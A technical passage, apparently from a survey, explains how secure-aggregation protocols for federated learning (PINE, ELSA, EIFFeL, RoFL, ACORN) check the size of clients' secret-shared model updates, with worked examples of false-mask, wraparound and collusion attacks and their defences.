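The client now splits a few dozen sums, instead of a million entries, into digits. PINE also uses a later form of Prio's polynomial proof, whose length grows with the square root of the number of multiplications. Rothblum and colleagues calculated how much each method adds to the client's upload for 64-bit shares and error probabilities of $2^{-50}$.

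| Entries in the update | Digits for every entry | PINE |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 1,500% | 22% |
| 100,000 | over 1,500% | 3.18% |
| 1 million | over 1,500% | 0.49% |
| 10 million | over 1,500% | 0.13% |

For an update with a million entries, the unchecked shares take 8 megabytes. Proving the size of every entry adds more than 120 megabytes, whereas PINE adds about 39 kilobytes.

They also describe a variant that doesn't need the random tests. The client draws a random vector $R$ of limited length and uses $-R$ and $x + R$ as the two shares. Each server checks directly that its own share is short, which limits the length of their sum, $x$. The shares are no longer completely random, though, so they reveal a little about the update. The noise in $R$ limits this leak under differential privacy, a standard that caps how much any output may depend on the hidden data. For a million entries,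 the variant's overhead is 0.32%, compared with 0.49% for the main protocol, which seems a small reduction for a weaker guarantee. The variant makes more sense for updates with 10,000 entries, where it reduces the overhead from 22% to 4.77%.

### Having the servers compute the squares

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) also uses two servers, but they compute the norm themselves, without a proof from the client. The client supplies only random numbers that speed up the computation, such as the pairs $a$ and $a^2$ described above.

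The format of the shares can limit the size of each entry, so that clients don't have to prove their entries are small. A client writes every entry with a fixed number $w$ of binary digits and gives each of two servers one random-looking bit per digit. The digit is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. With $w = 3$, no entry can exceed 7, whatever the client sends.

Before adding or squaring entries, the servers have to convert these bits into ordinary shares. For the bits $x_A$ and $x_B$, the digit is

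$$x = x_A + x_B - 2x_Ax_B$$

so the conversion takes one product per digit. The servers compute it by oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of two messages and the sender doesn't learn which. This normally requires costly preparation between the servers, but in ELSA the client generates the random material. Clients with slow connections can leave this work to the servers.

Since a malicious client could supply false squares, the servers ask for two pairs per entry, $(a, d)$ and $(\hat a, \hat d)$, and use up one to test the other. They choose a random odd number $t$, reveal $e = ta - \hat a$, and check that

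$$t^2 d - \hat d - 2tea + e^2 = 0$$

The check always passes if $d = a^2$ and $\hat d = \hat a^2$. A client that doesn't know $t$ in advance has almost no chance of passing it with false squares. The servers then square the entries, add up the results, and reveal only whether the sum is within the limit.

The digits prevent wraparound only if the modulus for the squares is large enough. Rathee and colleagues require $2w + \log_2 \ell$ bits for $\ell$ entries of $w$ bits each, so a million 32-bit entries would need 84 bits. But their speed tests default to 32-bit entries and a 64-bit modulus. The squares of four entries of $2^{31}$ add up to $2^{64}$, which is zero under this modulus, so an attacker could pass any limit. Their comparison with the system by Lycklama and colleagues uses 8-bit entries, for which 64 bits are more than enough.

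ELSA keeps the updates private whether a corrupt server is semi-honest or malicious. It guarantees that the norm checks and the sum are correct only if that server is semi-honest.

Keeping the updates private from a malicious server takes an extra step. While the servers convert digits, such a server could add an error to a message that the other server uses only if a certain hidden bit is 1. If the error appeared in the final sum, the malicious server would learn that the bit was 1. ELSA prevents this by having each client compute every message that honest servers would exchange about its update, which the client can do because it knows its own shares and supplied the random numbers. The client sends both servers a short fingerprint of these messages, and the honest server compares it with what it has received. If they differ, the honest server stops processing that client's update before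 it reveals any result. This protection raises the running time by 7–25%.

A malicious server could also get almost every client excluded, so that the sum contains only one honest update. The honest server therefore refuses to reveal a sum unless it includes a minimum number of updates.

### Using the clients as verifiers

A second independent server is hard to arrange, and in Prio's design it would have to do as much computing as the first. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the clients check each other's updates under the direction of a single server.

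They adapted Prio's proof for this purpose. Prio's verifiers need every share, so one missing or false share ruins the test. The clients in EIFFeL use Shamir's scheme instead. The designer chooses the largest number $m$ of malicious clients to tolerate, and any $m+1$ shares restore a value. A round has four steps:

1. The clients publish their encryption keys on a public bulletin board, and the server publishes the check.
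2. Each client splits its update and its proof into one share per client, encrypts the shares, and posts them. It also posts numbers with which the recipients can verify their shares.
3. The recipients verify their shares and report false ones. The server announces the random point $r$, and each client computes its share of the test result for every other client. From these shares, the server restores the results and identifies the updates that fail.
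4. Each client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the total to the server, which restores the sum.

Clients verify their shares in step 3 using a scheme by Feldman. Suppose that a client hides the number 39 in the line $39 + 12x$, as in the earlier example. It publishes $g^{39}$ and $g^{12}$, where $g$ is a public number in a system in which exponents are hard to recover. Client 2, which holds the share 63, checks that $g^{63} = g^{39}\,(g^{12})^2$. A client that receives a false share can prove that the share is false by publishing it.

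Feldman's basic scheme is risky for model updates. Anyone who sees $g^{39}$ can try small exponents until one fits, and a 16-bit entry has only 65,536 possible values. Pedersen's version is safer because it masks each published number with an additional random one.

A malicious client can also lie about its share of a test result. The server corrects such errors because the true shares all lie on one polynomial. If five clients should report 51, 63, 75, 87 and 99, and client 2 reports 64, four of the five points still lie on the line $39 + 12x$, while any other line passes through at most two. In general, the server can cope with $k$ false and $u$ missing shares among $n$ clients if

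$$2k + u < n - m - 1$$

If all $m$ malicious clients lie, $m$ must be less than $(n-1)/3$, so a round with 100 clients tolerates up to 32. Clients that go offline during the test also count towards $m$, because the server treats a missing answer as a sign of malice. This makes EIFFeL poorly suited to phones that often lose their connection.

In EIFFeL, clients do a lot of work in large rounds because each one handles a share of every other client's update, and each share is as long as the update itself. With 100 clients and a million weights, each client receives 100 million numbers. It also has to check them against $m+1$ published numbers for every weight of every client, which is 1.1 billion numbers when $m = 10$. The work per client therefore grows with $m\,n\,\ell$. If the system must tolerate a fixed fraction of malicious clients, $m$ grows in proportion to $n$, so doubling the number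 of clients quadruples each client's work. In the two-server systems, a client's work doesn't depend on the number of other clients.

In return, EIFFeL lets the server use any test that it can express as additions and multiplications, and change the test every round. For an L2 limit, the test must also exclude wraparound, by one of the methods described above.

### What collusion breaks

All four systems fail if too many verifiers work together, but hiding the updates and enforcing the limit require different numbers of honest parties.

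| System | Updates stay hidden if | The limit holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | at least one server is honest | all servers follow the protocol |
| PINE | at least one of the two servers is honest | both servers follow the protocol |
| ELSA | at least one of the two servers is honest | both servers follow the protocol |
| EIFFeL | at most $m$ clients are malicious | at most $m$ clients are malicious and the server runs the check honestly |

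If the two servers in PINE or ELSA pool their shares, they can read every update. They can do this after the round without leaving a trace in the protocol, so clients have to rely on contracts, audits and the operators' separate interests. The section on what the server can still learn discusses how far such trust is reasonable.

The size check protects the model from malicious clients only if every server is honest. In Prio's test, a malicious server can wait until the other server has published its share of the result and then publish the negative of that number. The two shares add up to zero, so the servers accept an oversized update from a client working with the malicious server. The malicious server can also get an honest client rejected by publishing a wrong share. It can plant a backdoor without any client's help by adding a vector of its choice to its own total before the servers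 combine their totals.

Adding servers to Prio makes updates more private but the size limit less reliable. With five servers, all five have to collude to read an update, but any one of them can corrupt the result. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this because operators can identify and remove a faulty server by other means when there are only a few. *AlphaFL*, a successor to ELSA, is secure against malicious servers as well as malicious clients. It supports L∞ and L2 checks and takes 25–79% longer to run than ELSA.

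In EIFFeL, any $m+1$ clients can reconstruct every other client's update by pooling their shares. With $m = 10$, an attacker needs to control only 11 of the 100 clients in a round. Setting $m = 32$ raises this number to 33 but roughly triples the work. The server's operator could try the same attack with fake clients, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues require every client to register an identity that others can verify. As in the two-server systems, the server could help an accomplice get an oversized update accepted, for example by revealing $r$ in advance. EIFFeL doesn't defend against this, because the server's operator is assumed to want a sound model.

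### Standards and deployments

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is working on a standard for Prio-type aggregation. The main document, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), specifies how clients upload shares to two servers and how the servers check and add them. Version 20, dated 21 October 2026, is still a draft. The working group has reached consensus, but the document needs another revision and has to wait for a second document it cites.

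*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, version 22, August 2026), a separate draft, covers the cryptography. It defines Prio3, a faster successor to the original Prio. Version 18 listed five variants of Prio3, for counts, sums, sums of vectors, histograms and vectors with several ones. None of these variants enforces an L2 limit, and Geoghegan and colleagues don't list one that does in their October draft.

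The variant for sums of vectors comes closest. It proves that every entry lies in a given range, which limits the L∞ norm if clients shift their entries to make them positive. In version 18, Barnes and colleagues halved the number of digits that some of these range proofs need, but a client still has to send the digits of every entry.

PINE would fill the gap. Chen and Patton, engineers at Apple and Cloudflare, proposed it for what they described as private and robust federated learning. They submitted their draft, *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (2024), to the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister organisation, in March 2024. A presentation from the same year, *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement*, put PINE's communication for an update with 100,000 entries at one fifteenth of Prio3's. Chen and Patton last revised the draft in February 2025. It expired that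 August and has no formal standing.

Several organisations already split data between servers. Rathee and colleagues name Firefox's collection of usage data and the analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications. Both gather statistics rather than model updates, and the paper doesn't mention a norm check in either. An operator who wants an L2 limit on secret-shared updates therefore has no finished standard to adopt. They could start from the expired PINE draft, which came with reference code and test data, or from ELSA's published code, which needs a larger modulus for the squares if the entries have 32 bits.

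## Checking the size with a proof from each client

An operator without a second independent server can ask every client for a zero-knowledge proof. Each client masks its update in the usual way and attaches a proof that the hidden vector is within the size limit. The server verifies this proof on its own. Because of the attack with false masks, the server also needs evidence that the clients' masks add up to the total it removes.

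Two published systems add both checks to pairwise masking. In RoFL, by Lycklama and colleagues, clients commit to every weight separately. In ACORN-detect, by Bell and colleagues, clients commit to the whole update at once, which makes the messages far smaller but the proofs more complex.

### Commitments that add up

Both systems build on the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number $v$, a client draws a random number $r$ and publishes

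$$C = g^v h^r$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public members of a group, a set of numbers that can be multiplied with each other without leaving the set. Suppose that the arithmetic is modulo 23, with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$. The powers of both numbers repeat after 11 steps, so exponents count modulo 11. One client commits to 4 with the random number 3, and another commits to 2 with the random number 2:

$$2^4 \cdot 3^3 \equiv 18, \qquad 2^2 \cdot 3^2 \equiv 13 \pmod{23}$$

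Modulo 23, the product of 18 and 13 is 4, which equals $2^6 \cdot 3^5$. This is a commitment to 6 with the random number 5. Anyone can therefore combine commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum without learning either number.

The commitment 18 doesn't reveal that the first client chose 4, because $2^2 \cdot 3^6$ is also 18, and every other value has a matching random number too. But a client with two such openings could commit to 4 and later claim 2. To find a second opening, it needs the discrete logarithm of $h$, the exponent $a$ such that $g^a = h$. Here $a = 8$ is easy to find by trial. Real systems use a group of about $2^{252}$ points on an elliptic curve, where conventional computers have no feasible way to find $a$.

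Clients often have to show that they know an exponent without revealing it. Suppose a client knows the $r$ in $X = h^r$. In Schnorr's proof, it picks a random $\kappa$ and sends $K = h^\kappa$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $e$, and the client answers with $t = \kappa + er$. The verifier accepts if

$$h^t = K X^e$$

The random $\kappa$ hides $r$ in the answer. A client that doesn't know $r$ can prepare a correct answer for one challenge at most.

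To avoid the exchange of messages, the client can compute the challenge as a hash of everything it has sent so far, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. Ma and colleagues also include the training round's public parameters and the client's identity in the hash. Otherwise a client might reuse an old proof or copy another client's.

### RoFL: a commitment for every weight

In RoFL, a client replaces each entry of its masked update with an ElGamal commitment. For an entry $x$ with mask $k$, it sends the pair

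$$(g^x h^k,\; g^k)$$

The first part is a Pedersen commitment whose random number is the mask from the aggregation protocol. Because the server computes the sum from these same commitments, a client can't prove that one update is small and then send a different one.

Suppose the two clients above have updates of 4 and 2 and masks of 3 and 2. They send (18, 8) and (13, 4). The server multiplies the first parts to get 4 and the second parts to get 9. It has restored the total mask, 5, from the clients' secret shares.

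The server first checks the total mask, 5, against the product of the second parts, 9. They match because $2^5 \equiv 9$. If the second client had used a mask of 4 instead of 2, its second part would have been 16, and the product would have been 13 instead of 9. Each client must also prove to the server that both parts of every pair contain the same mask, which it can do with a variant of Schnorr's proof.

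The server then removes the mask by dividing 4 by $3^5$, which gives 18. This is $2^6$, so the sum of the updates is 6. Finding this exponent is again a discrete logarithm problem, but an easy one because the exponent is small. With 1,000 clients and 8-bit entries, there are only 255,001 possible sums, so the server can look up the answer in a table of powers.

If the total mask is wrong, the server abandons the round and starts again with other clients. The check doesn't show which client used the wrong mask.

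### Range proofs and squares in RoFL

For an L∞ limit, each client proves that every committed entry lies in a fixed range. Lycklama and colleagues use Bulletproofs, a proof system that works directly on Pedersen commitments. As in Prio, the client commits to each entry's binary digits and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. Signed entries first need an offset, which the server can add by multiplying each commitment by a power of $g$.

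Random challenges combine the conditions for all digits of all entries into a single statement about an inner product, the sum of the products of two vectors' entries. Sending these vectors would reveal the update, so the client folds them in half repeatedly. It splits vector $a$ into halves $a_L$ and $a_R$, splits $b$ in the same way, and combines the halves using a random challenge $u$:

$$a' = u\,a_L + u^{-1}a_R, \qquad b' = u^{-1}b_L + u\,b_R$$

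$$\langle a', b' \rangle = \langle a, b \rangle + u^2 \langle a_L, b_R \rangle + u^{-2} \langle a_R, b_L \rangle$$

The client commits to the two cross terms before it learns $u$. Take $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (3, 4)$ modulo 101, with an inner product of 11 and cross terms of 4 and 6. For $u = 2$, the folded vectors are the single numbers 3 and 60, and their product is 180, which is 79 modulo 101. The formula gives $11 + 4 \cdot 4 + 76 \cdot 6 = 483$, which is also 79 modulo 101. A client that lied about the inner product would have to guess $u$ to make the two sides match.

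Each fold halves the vectors and adds only two group members to the proof. For $\ell$ entries with $b$-bit ranges, the complete range proof has

$$2(\log_2 b + \log_2 \ell) + 4$$

group members of 32 bytes each. For 131,072 entries of 8 bits, this is about 1.4 kilobytes. Folding alone is not zero-knowledge, as Ma and colleagues point out, so the client must also blind the vectors with random ones before it starts.

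The range proof is short, but each commitment pair takes 64 bytes, and the proof that both parts contain the same mask adds about 128 bytes. RoFL clients therefore send about 192 bytes for every 8-bit weight. The RoFL paper also tests Groth16, a proof system whose proofs took only 192 bytes for 8,192 entries. However, Groth16 needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates secret numbers and must then delete them, because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs.

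For an L2 limit, RoFL clients also commit to the square of each entry. Let $c = g^x h^k$ be the first part of the pair for entry $x$, and let $c' = g^{x^2} h^s$ be the commitment to the square, where $s$ is a new random number. Raising $c$ to the power $x$ gives $g^{x^2} h^{kx}$, so

$$c' = c^{\,x}\, h^{\,s - kx}$$

The client proves that the same hidden $x$ is the exponent of $g$ in one commitment and of $c$ in the other. If $c'$ contained any other number, the client couldn't write $c'$ in this form.

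The server multiplies the commitments to the squares to get a commitment to their sum, and the client adds a range proof for the sum. With the update (3, −2) from the earlier example, the server multiplies commitments to 9 and 4 to get a commitment to 13, and the client proves that the committed value is at most 25. The client still has to prove the range of each entry to exclude wraparound, so an L2 limit in RoFL always takes more work than an L∞ limit.

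### ACORN-detect: a commitment for the whole update

Bell and colleagues reduce the messages by extending the Pedersen commitment to a vector. With a different public group member $g_j$ for each entry, the commitment to an update $x$ is

$$C = h^r g_1^{x_1} g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_\ell^{x_\ell}$$

This takes 32 bytes however long the update is. The client sends its masked update as ordinary numbers, along with one commitment to the update and one to its mask. It then proves three statements:

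1. The masked update is the sum of the committed update and the committed mask.
2. Every entry of the committed update lies in the permitted range.
3. The L2 norm of the committed update is within the limit, if the operator sets one.

The clients also prove jointly that their committed masks add up to the total that the server removes. These proofs prevent the false-mask attack described earlier, in which client 2 sent 72, the sum of an update of 57 and a mask of 15, even though the limit on updates was 10. If the client commits to its real update of 57, the range proof fails. If it commits to an update of 7, it also has to commit to a mask of 65 to match the 72 it sent. The committed masks then add up to 50 more than the total that the server removes, so the joint proof fails.

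The first statement is really one equation per entry, but a random challenge $\rho$ reduces the equations to one. With $y_j$ for the masked entry and $k_j$ for the mask, the client proves that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \rho^{\,j-1}(y_j - x_j - k_j) = 0 \pmod q$$

The left-hand side is a polynomial in $\rho$. If any entry is wrong, the polynomial has fewer than $\ell$ zeros, so a false statement passes with probability below $\ell/q$. For a million entries and the 250-bit modulus in their system, this probability is less than $2^{-230}$.

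Because the modulus is so large, clients can pack several entries into each number they send. The sum of 500 clients' 16-bit entries fits into 25 bits, so one number holds ten entries, and a million entries take about 3.4 megabytes. With packing, an oversized entry would spill over into its neighbour, just as adding 150 to the last two digits of 407 also changes the first digit. So the server needs the range proof even if it enforces only an L2 limit.

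### Proving a range with three squares

A range proof based on binary digits would need 16 hidden digits for each 16-bit entry, while ACORN-detect needs only three extra numbers. It uses the facts that a negative number is never a sum of squares of whole numbers, and that every positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of three such squares.

For an entry $x$ that must lie between $-b$ and $b$, consider

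$$4(b^2 - x^2) + 1$$

This number always leaves a remainder of 1, and it is positive exactly when $x$ is in range. An honest client can therefore find three numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$ for which

$$4x^2 + u^2 + v^2 + w^2 = 4b^2 + 1$$

Suppose $b = 5$ and the entry is 3. The number is $4(25 - 9) + 1 = 65$, which is $6^2 + 5^2 + 2^2$. The client commits to 3, 6, 5 and 2 and proves that $4 \cdot 3^2 + 6^2 + 5^2 + 2^2 = 101$. For an entry of 7, the number is −95, which is negative and so cannot be a sum of three squares. Bell and colleagues write the equation for entries from 0 to $t-1$, while Ma and colleagues use this signed version. Shifting each entry by $b$ converts one version into the other.

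Wraparound could still defeat the check. Modulo 409, −95 is the same as 314, which is $13^2 + 12^2 + 1^2$. A client with the entry 7 could commit to 13, 12 and 1, and the left-hand side would be 510, or 101 modulo 409. To prevent this, the client also has to prove that $2x$, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are all smaller than

$$\sqrt{q/4}$$

Their squares then add up to less than $q$, so the equation can't wrap around. In the example, this bound is about 10.1. The honest client's numbers (6, 6, 5 and 2) are below it, but the malicious client's 14, 13 and 12 are not.

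The client also has to prove that both sides of the inner product contain the same numbers. Otherwise it could replace a square with the product of 1 and −95, and the entry 7 would pass. ACORN-detect clients therefore commit to the numbers twice, once for each side, and prove that the two commitments match.

### A loose bound is enough

The range proof inside the main range proof can be much looser than the main one. With a 250-bit modulus, its bound of $\sqrt{q/4}$ is about $2^{124}$, while the numbers in an honest client's proof for 16-bit entries are at most about $2^{16}$.

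The loose bound comes from random sums like those in PINE, but here the client publishes the sums under a random mask:

1. The client commits to all the numbers it has to bound, and to 128 large random numbers.
2. A hash of these commitments determines 128 random selections, with the same probabilities as in PINE.
3. The client computes the 128 sums, adds one of the random numbers to each, and publishes the results. If any result is outside a fixed range, it starts again with new random numbers.
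4. It proves with an inner product that the results match the commitments.

If even one committed number is too large, each result is out of range with a probability of at least 1/2, whatever random numbers the client chose, so all 128 are in range with a probability of at most $2^{-128}$. This probability has to be lower than the $2^{-50}$ in PINE because here the client computes the hash itself and can try many commitments in private until one passes. A trillion attempts raise its chance to about $2^{-88}$.

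The restarts protect the honest client's privacy. A result near the end of the range would suggest that the hidden sum was large, so the client keeps only attempts in which all the results fall within a somewhat narrower range. This makes every possible result equally likely, regardless of the client's update. According to Ma and colleagues, the client needs 2.7 attempts on average.

Bell and colleagues require the proven bound to exceed the honest client's largest number by a factor of more than 2,500 times the square root of the vector's length. For a million entries with three extra numbers each, that factor is about five million. A bound this loose would be useless as a size limit, but it only has to rule out wraparound. Five million times $2^{16}$ is about $2^{38}$, far below $2^{124}$, where wraparound becomes possible.

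### The L2 limit with four squares

For an L2 limit, the client needs just four extra numbers for the entire update, because every whole number from zero upwards is a sum of four squares. If the limit is $\beta$, an honest client can find $a_1$ to $a_4$ for which

$$\lVert x \rVert_2^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 = \beta^2$$

For the update (3, −2) and a limit of 5, the squared norm is 13. Subtracting it from the squared limit of 25 leaves 12, which equals $3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2$. An update over the limit would leave a negative remainder, which cannot be a sum of integer squares. Random sums again rule out wraparound, with the slightly lower bound for each number given in the section on number formats.

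Some whole numbers, such as 7, need four squares. Multiplying a whole number by 4 and adding 1 always gives a sum of three squares, but needing one fewer number makes no practical difference in an update with a million entries.

With this method, an L∞ limit takes more work to prove than an L2 limit, the reverse of RoFL. RoFL's L2 proof contains an L∞ proof and adds a commitment for every entry. In the design by Ma and colleagues, the main inner product has about $\ell$ entries for an L2 limit and about $4\ell$ for an L∞ limit. Choosing an L∞ limit because it is simpler may therefore lead to a slower proof.

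### Proving the total mask together

In ACORN-detect, each client $i$ has committed to its mask $k_i$ with a random number $r_i$. The server multiplies all these commitments and divides the result by the product of the $g_j$, each raised to the corresponding entry of the total mask it has restored. If the masks add up correctly, the exponents of every $g_j$ cancel, and the remainder is

$$D = h^{\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}$$

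If the total is wrong in even one entry, $D$ also contains a power of some $g_j$, and no client can write $D$ as a power of $h$. So the clients need to prove that they jointly know the exponent in $D$, although each knows only its own $r_i$.

They can do this because the answers in Schnorr's proof add up. Client $i$ sends $K_i = h^{\kappa_i}$, receives the same challenge $e$ as everyone else, and answers with $t_i = \kappa_i + er_i$. The server checks that

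$$h^{\,t_1 + \dots + t_n} = D^e K_1 K_2 \cdots K_n$$

The clients never have to communicate with one another. As in RoFL, if a check fails, the server can't tell which client is to blame and has to give up.

No client sees all the $K_i$, so the clients can't compute the challenge with a hash, and the server picks it instead. A malicious server might choose a challenge that depends on the clients' messages to learn something from the answers. To prevent this, the server has to commit to the challenge before it receives the $K_i$. It reveals the challenge afterwards, and each client checks it against the commitment before answering.

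The server can still learn more than it needs from the individual answers. It can divide $h^{t_i}$ by $K_i$ to get $h^{er_i}$, and since it knows $e$, it can compute $h^{r_i}$ and remove the random factor from the client's commitment to its mask. Combining the result with the masked update gives the product of the $g_j$ raised to the entries of the packed update, with no randomness left. The server can't read a dense update of a million weights from this product, but it can test a guess at the entire update. This could expose very short updates, or updates that are almost all zeros. Anyone building the check as described in the paper by Bell and colleagues should consider hiding the individual answers behind masks that cancel in the sum.

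### The dropout error and its correction

As published, ACORN-detect can fail even if every client is honest. To save a round of communication, Bell and colleagues merged the joint proof into the aggregation protocol's messages. Each client sends $K_i$ with its masked update and $t_i$ with a later message, but the server decides which updates to include as soon as the masked updates arrive.

Ma and colleagues noticed that a client can drop out between these two messages, leaving its update in the sum but its answer missing. The other clients can use their secret shares to help the server restore the missing client's masks, but they don't have shares of $r_i$, so they can't answer the challenge for it. The joint check then fails and the server aborts.

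This would happen often. If each of 500 clients has a 1% chance of dropping out between the two messages, all of them remain in only 0.7% of rounds. Even if the chance is 0.1%, the server would lose about 40% of rounds.

To correct this, the server collects the answers in a separate exchange, directly after the masked updates, and then includes only the clients that have sent both. It treats a client that sent only a masked update as a dropout, and the self-mask still protects that update. The extra exchange raises the number of communication rounds from six to seven, as Ma and colleagues count them. They count six for RoFL, whose mask check doesn't have this problem because clients send everything the server needs along with their commitments.

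Ma and colleagues also question the designers' claim that RoFL and ACORN-detect keep updates private from a malicious server. The usual proof for masking protocols uses a simulator that sends random numbers in place of the masked updates. Once the simulator knows which clients remain, it changes the masks so that the sum is correct. In these two systems, the clients have already committed to their masks by then, so the simulator can't change them. Bell and colleagues say that the full version of their paper contains a proof, whereas Ma and colleagues say that neither system comes with a formal one. The objection isn't an attack, and Ma and colleagues add that it doesn't rule out protocols secure against such a server. Until this is settled, a cautious operator should claim privacy only against a semi-honest server.

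### What a quantum computer would break

RoFL and ACORN-detect both assume that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Shor's algorithm computes them efficiently on a large enough quantum computer. A client with such a machine could find the exponent that links $g$ and $h$, open a Pedersen commitment to any number, and pass the size check with an update of any size.

To forge a proof, an attacker would need a quantum computer during the training round, since a proof forged years later can't change a model that the server has already trained. Privacy is more urgent because an attacker can record messages today and decrypt them later. In RoFL, a quantum computer could recover the mask from $g^k$, the second part of each ElGamal commitment, and the mask would reveal the update entry. In ACORN-detect, the commitment hides the update even from a quantum computer, but the clients derive their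 pairwise masks from Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which also relies on discrete logarithms. The masked updates are therefore still at risk unless the operator replaces the key agreement.

Lattice problems are the main alternative. The masking variant with a short key relies on one of them, ring learning with errors. But masking with lattices doesn't make the size check safe from quantum computers if the proofs still use Bulletproofs, as they do in Armadillo.

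In a lattice proof, a client has to show that it knows a vector $s$ with small entries that satisfies $As = u$ modulo $q$, where $A$ and $u$ are public. *Lattice based zero knowledge proofs 1* (Nguyen, 2025) shows how to adapt Schnorr's proof to do this. The client sends $w = Ay$ for a random short vector $y$, receives a small challenge $c$, and answers with $z = y + cs$. The verifier checks that $Az = w + cu$ and that $z$ is short. Without the length check, anyone could find a suitable $z$ by solving linear equations. The challenge has to be small because a large one would make an honest client's answer too long.

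Because the verifier measures $z$ rather than $s$, the proof can enforce a looser limit than intended. For standard lattice proofs, *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) puts this slack at a factor proportional to the square root of the vector's length. For a million weights, the square root is 1,000, and the cap on a malicious client's influence would grow by the full slack factor. Bulletproofs enforce the limit exactly. TAPAS, a system with two servers, reduces the slack by splitting the vector into blocks and proving each block separately. If an attempt for one block fails, the client repeats only that block. If ten blocks each had a one-in-three chance of success and all had to succeed together, the client would need about 59,000 attempts on average.

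*LZKSA* (Lu and Lu, 2025) applies lattice proofs to the single-server setting. Its seven proofs, based on ring learning with errors, together check that clients used the correct masking keys and that their updates meet L∞ and L2 limits. They can also check an update's cosine similarity, a measure of its direction that the proofs in RoFL and ACORN-detect don't cover. Lu and Lu report that generating a norm proof takes about a thousandth as long as in those two systems.

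Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou report that LZKSA's proofs provide neither soundness nor zero-knowledge. If they are right, a client could prove a false statement about its norm, and the proofs could leak information about honest updates. They developed a competing system, but their objection concerns the two properties that define a zero-knowledge proof, so it matters more than any gain in speed. Lu and Lu added security proofs in an expanded version of their paper. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which one of them co-wrote, builds on LZKSA and describes its guarantees as intact. A builder shouldn't rely on LZKSA until independent cryptographers have resolved the dispute.

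The criticism doesn't apply to all lattice proofs. For example, *Lattice-Based Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Applications*, by Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and Plançon, gives a practical protocol for proving that a hidden vector is short. But a builder would have to adapt such a protocol to secure aggregation and work out how tightly it enforces the limit.

No one has proved that discrete logarithms or lattice problems are hard. A large enough quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms with Shor's algorithm. Lattice problems underlie the US post-quantum standards FIPS 203 and FIPS 204, and in 2026 Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, as well as Liu and colleagues, still relied on them for protection against quantum computers. The security level of a lattice-based scheme is estimated from how fast the best known attacks run. Ma and colleagues estimate that a conventional computer would need about $2^{121}$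 steps to break Armadillo's masks. Such estimates can fall as attacks improve, so a builder should recalculate them before setting the parameters.

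## Removing clients that fail the check

When a check fails, the server can discard the round, find out which client is to blame, or finish the sum without that client. Discarding the round is the simplest response and keeps an oversized update out of the model, but it lets a single malicious client stop the training whenever the server selects that client.

### Aborting, identifying and finishing

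Cryptographers distinguish three guarantees. Security with abort means the server gets either a correct sum or none. Identifiable abort means it also learns who cheated. Guaranteed output delivery means the server always gets a correct sum, as long as the numbers of cheating clients and dropouts stay within set limits.

In RoFL and ACORN-detect, the server can trace a bad norm proof to the client that sent it, but it cannot trace a false mask. ACORN-detect, as published by Bell and colleagues, aborts in both cases. EIFFeL, in which clients verify each other's updates, leaves out the updates that fail. Ma and colleagues list EIFFeL in their comparison table as able to finish despite malicious clients, but they write in the text that it may abort.

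If a share $\varepsilon$ of all clients is malicious and the server selects $n$ at random, the chance that a round contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With 500 clients per round, attackers can make 39% of rounds fail if one client in every thousand is malicious, and 99% if one in every hundred is. They don't need to know anything about the model, since one wrong number in a mask is enough to make a round fail.

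If 20 hospitals all take part in every round, one of them can stop training permanently. The server could leave out one hospital at a time and see which round succeeds. But an attacker that knows who is taking part can follow the protocol whenever a particular honest hospital is absent, which makes that hospital look guilty.

Retrying also carries a privacy risk. By the time ACORN-detect's mask check fails, the server already has the sum, including the cheater's error. If the remaining clients resubmit the same updates but one honest client has dropped out, a server that colludes with the cheater can recover the missing client's update. It subtracts the new sum from the old one, then removes the cheater's update and error, which it already knows. A retry should therefore use different clients.

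### The masks a removed client leaves behind

With pairwise masks, the server can't remove a client just by deleting its message, because the other clients' messages still contain the masks they share with it, as after a dropout. In the earlier three-client example, deleting client 2's message would leave the masks 30 and 81 in the sum.

The server can treat client 2 as a dropout and ask the other clients for shares of its mask key, but only if they haven't yet sent shares of its self-mask seed, because honest clients never reveal both. The server therefore has to verify the norm proofs before it announces which clients remain. In the detailed description of ACORN-detect, the server verifies them after the announcement, so it can only abort if a proof fails. The extra exchange that corrects the protocol's dropout error gives the server time to verify the proofs before the announcement.

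To save time, the server can verify all proofs as a batch, but a failed batch doesn't show which proof is bad. The server can split the batch in half, test each half, and repeat with the half that fails. This finds one bad proof among 1,024 in at most 20 further tests. The code by Ma and colleagues verifies every proof separately after a failure, so one malicious client can cancel the time saved by batching.

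A false mask is harder to deal with because the server first has to find out who used it.

### ACORN-robust

ACORN-robust, the second protocol by Bell and colleagues, has each client commit to its pairwise masks separately. The two neighbours that share a mask must make identical commitments to it. In the earlier attack, client 2 subtracted 80 instead of the 30 it shared with client 1. Under ACORN-robust, client 2 must commit to 80 to account for the message it sent, while client 1 commits to 30. When the server sees that the commitments differ, it finds the cheater by examining small messages that the clients stored earlier.

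This comparison fails if both neighbours are malicious. Suppose clients 2 and 3 should share the mask 81 but both commit to 31. Client 2 sends

$$7 - 30 + 31 + 64 = 72$$

and client 3 drops out. The server restores the mask 81 from the secret shares and removes it, which leaves an error of 31 − 81 = −50, or 50 modulo 100. Client 2 has again turned its update of 7 into 57.

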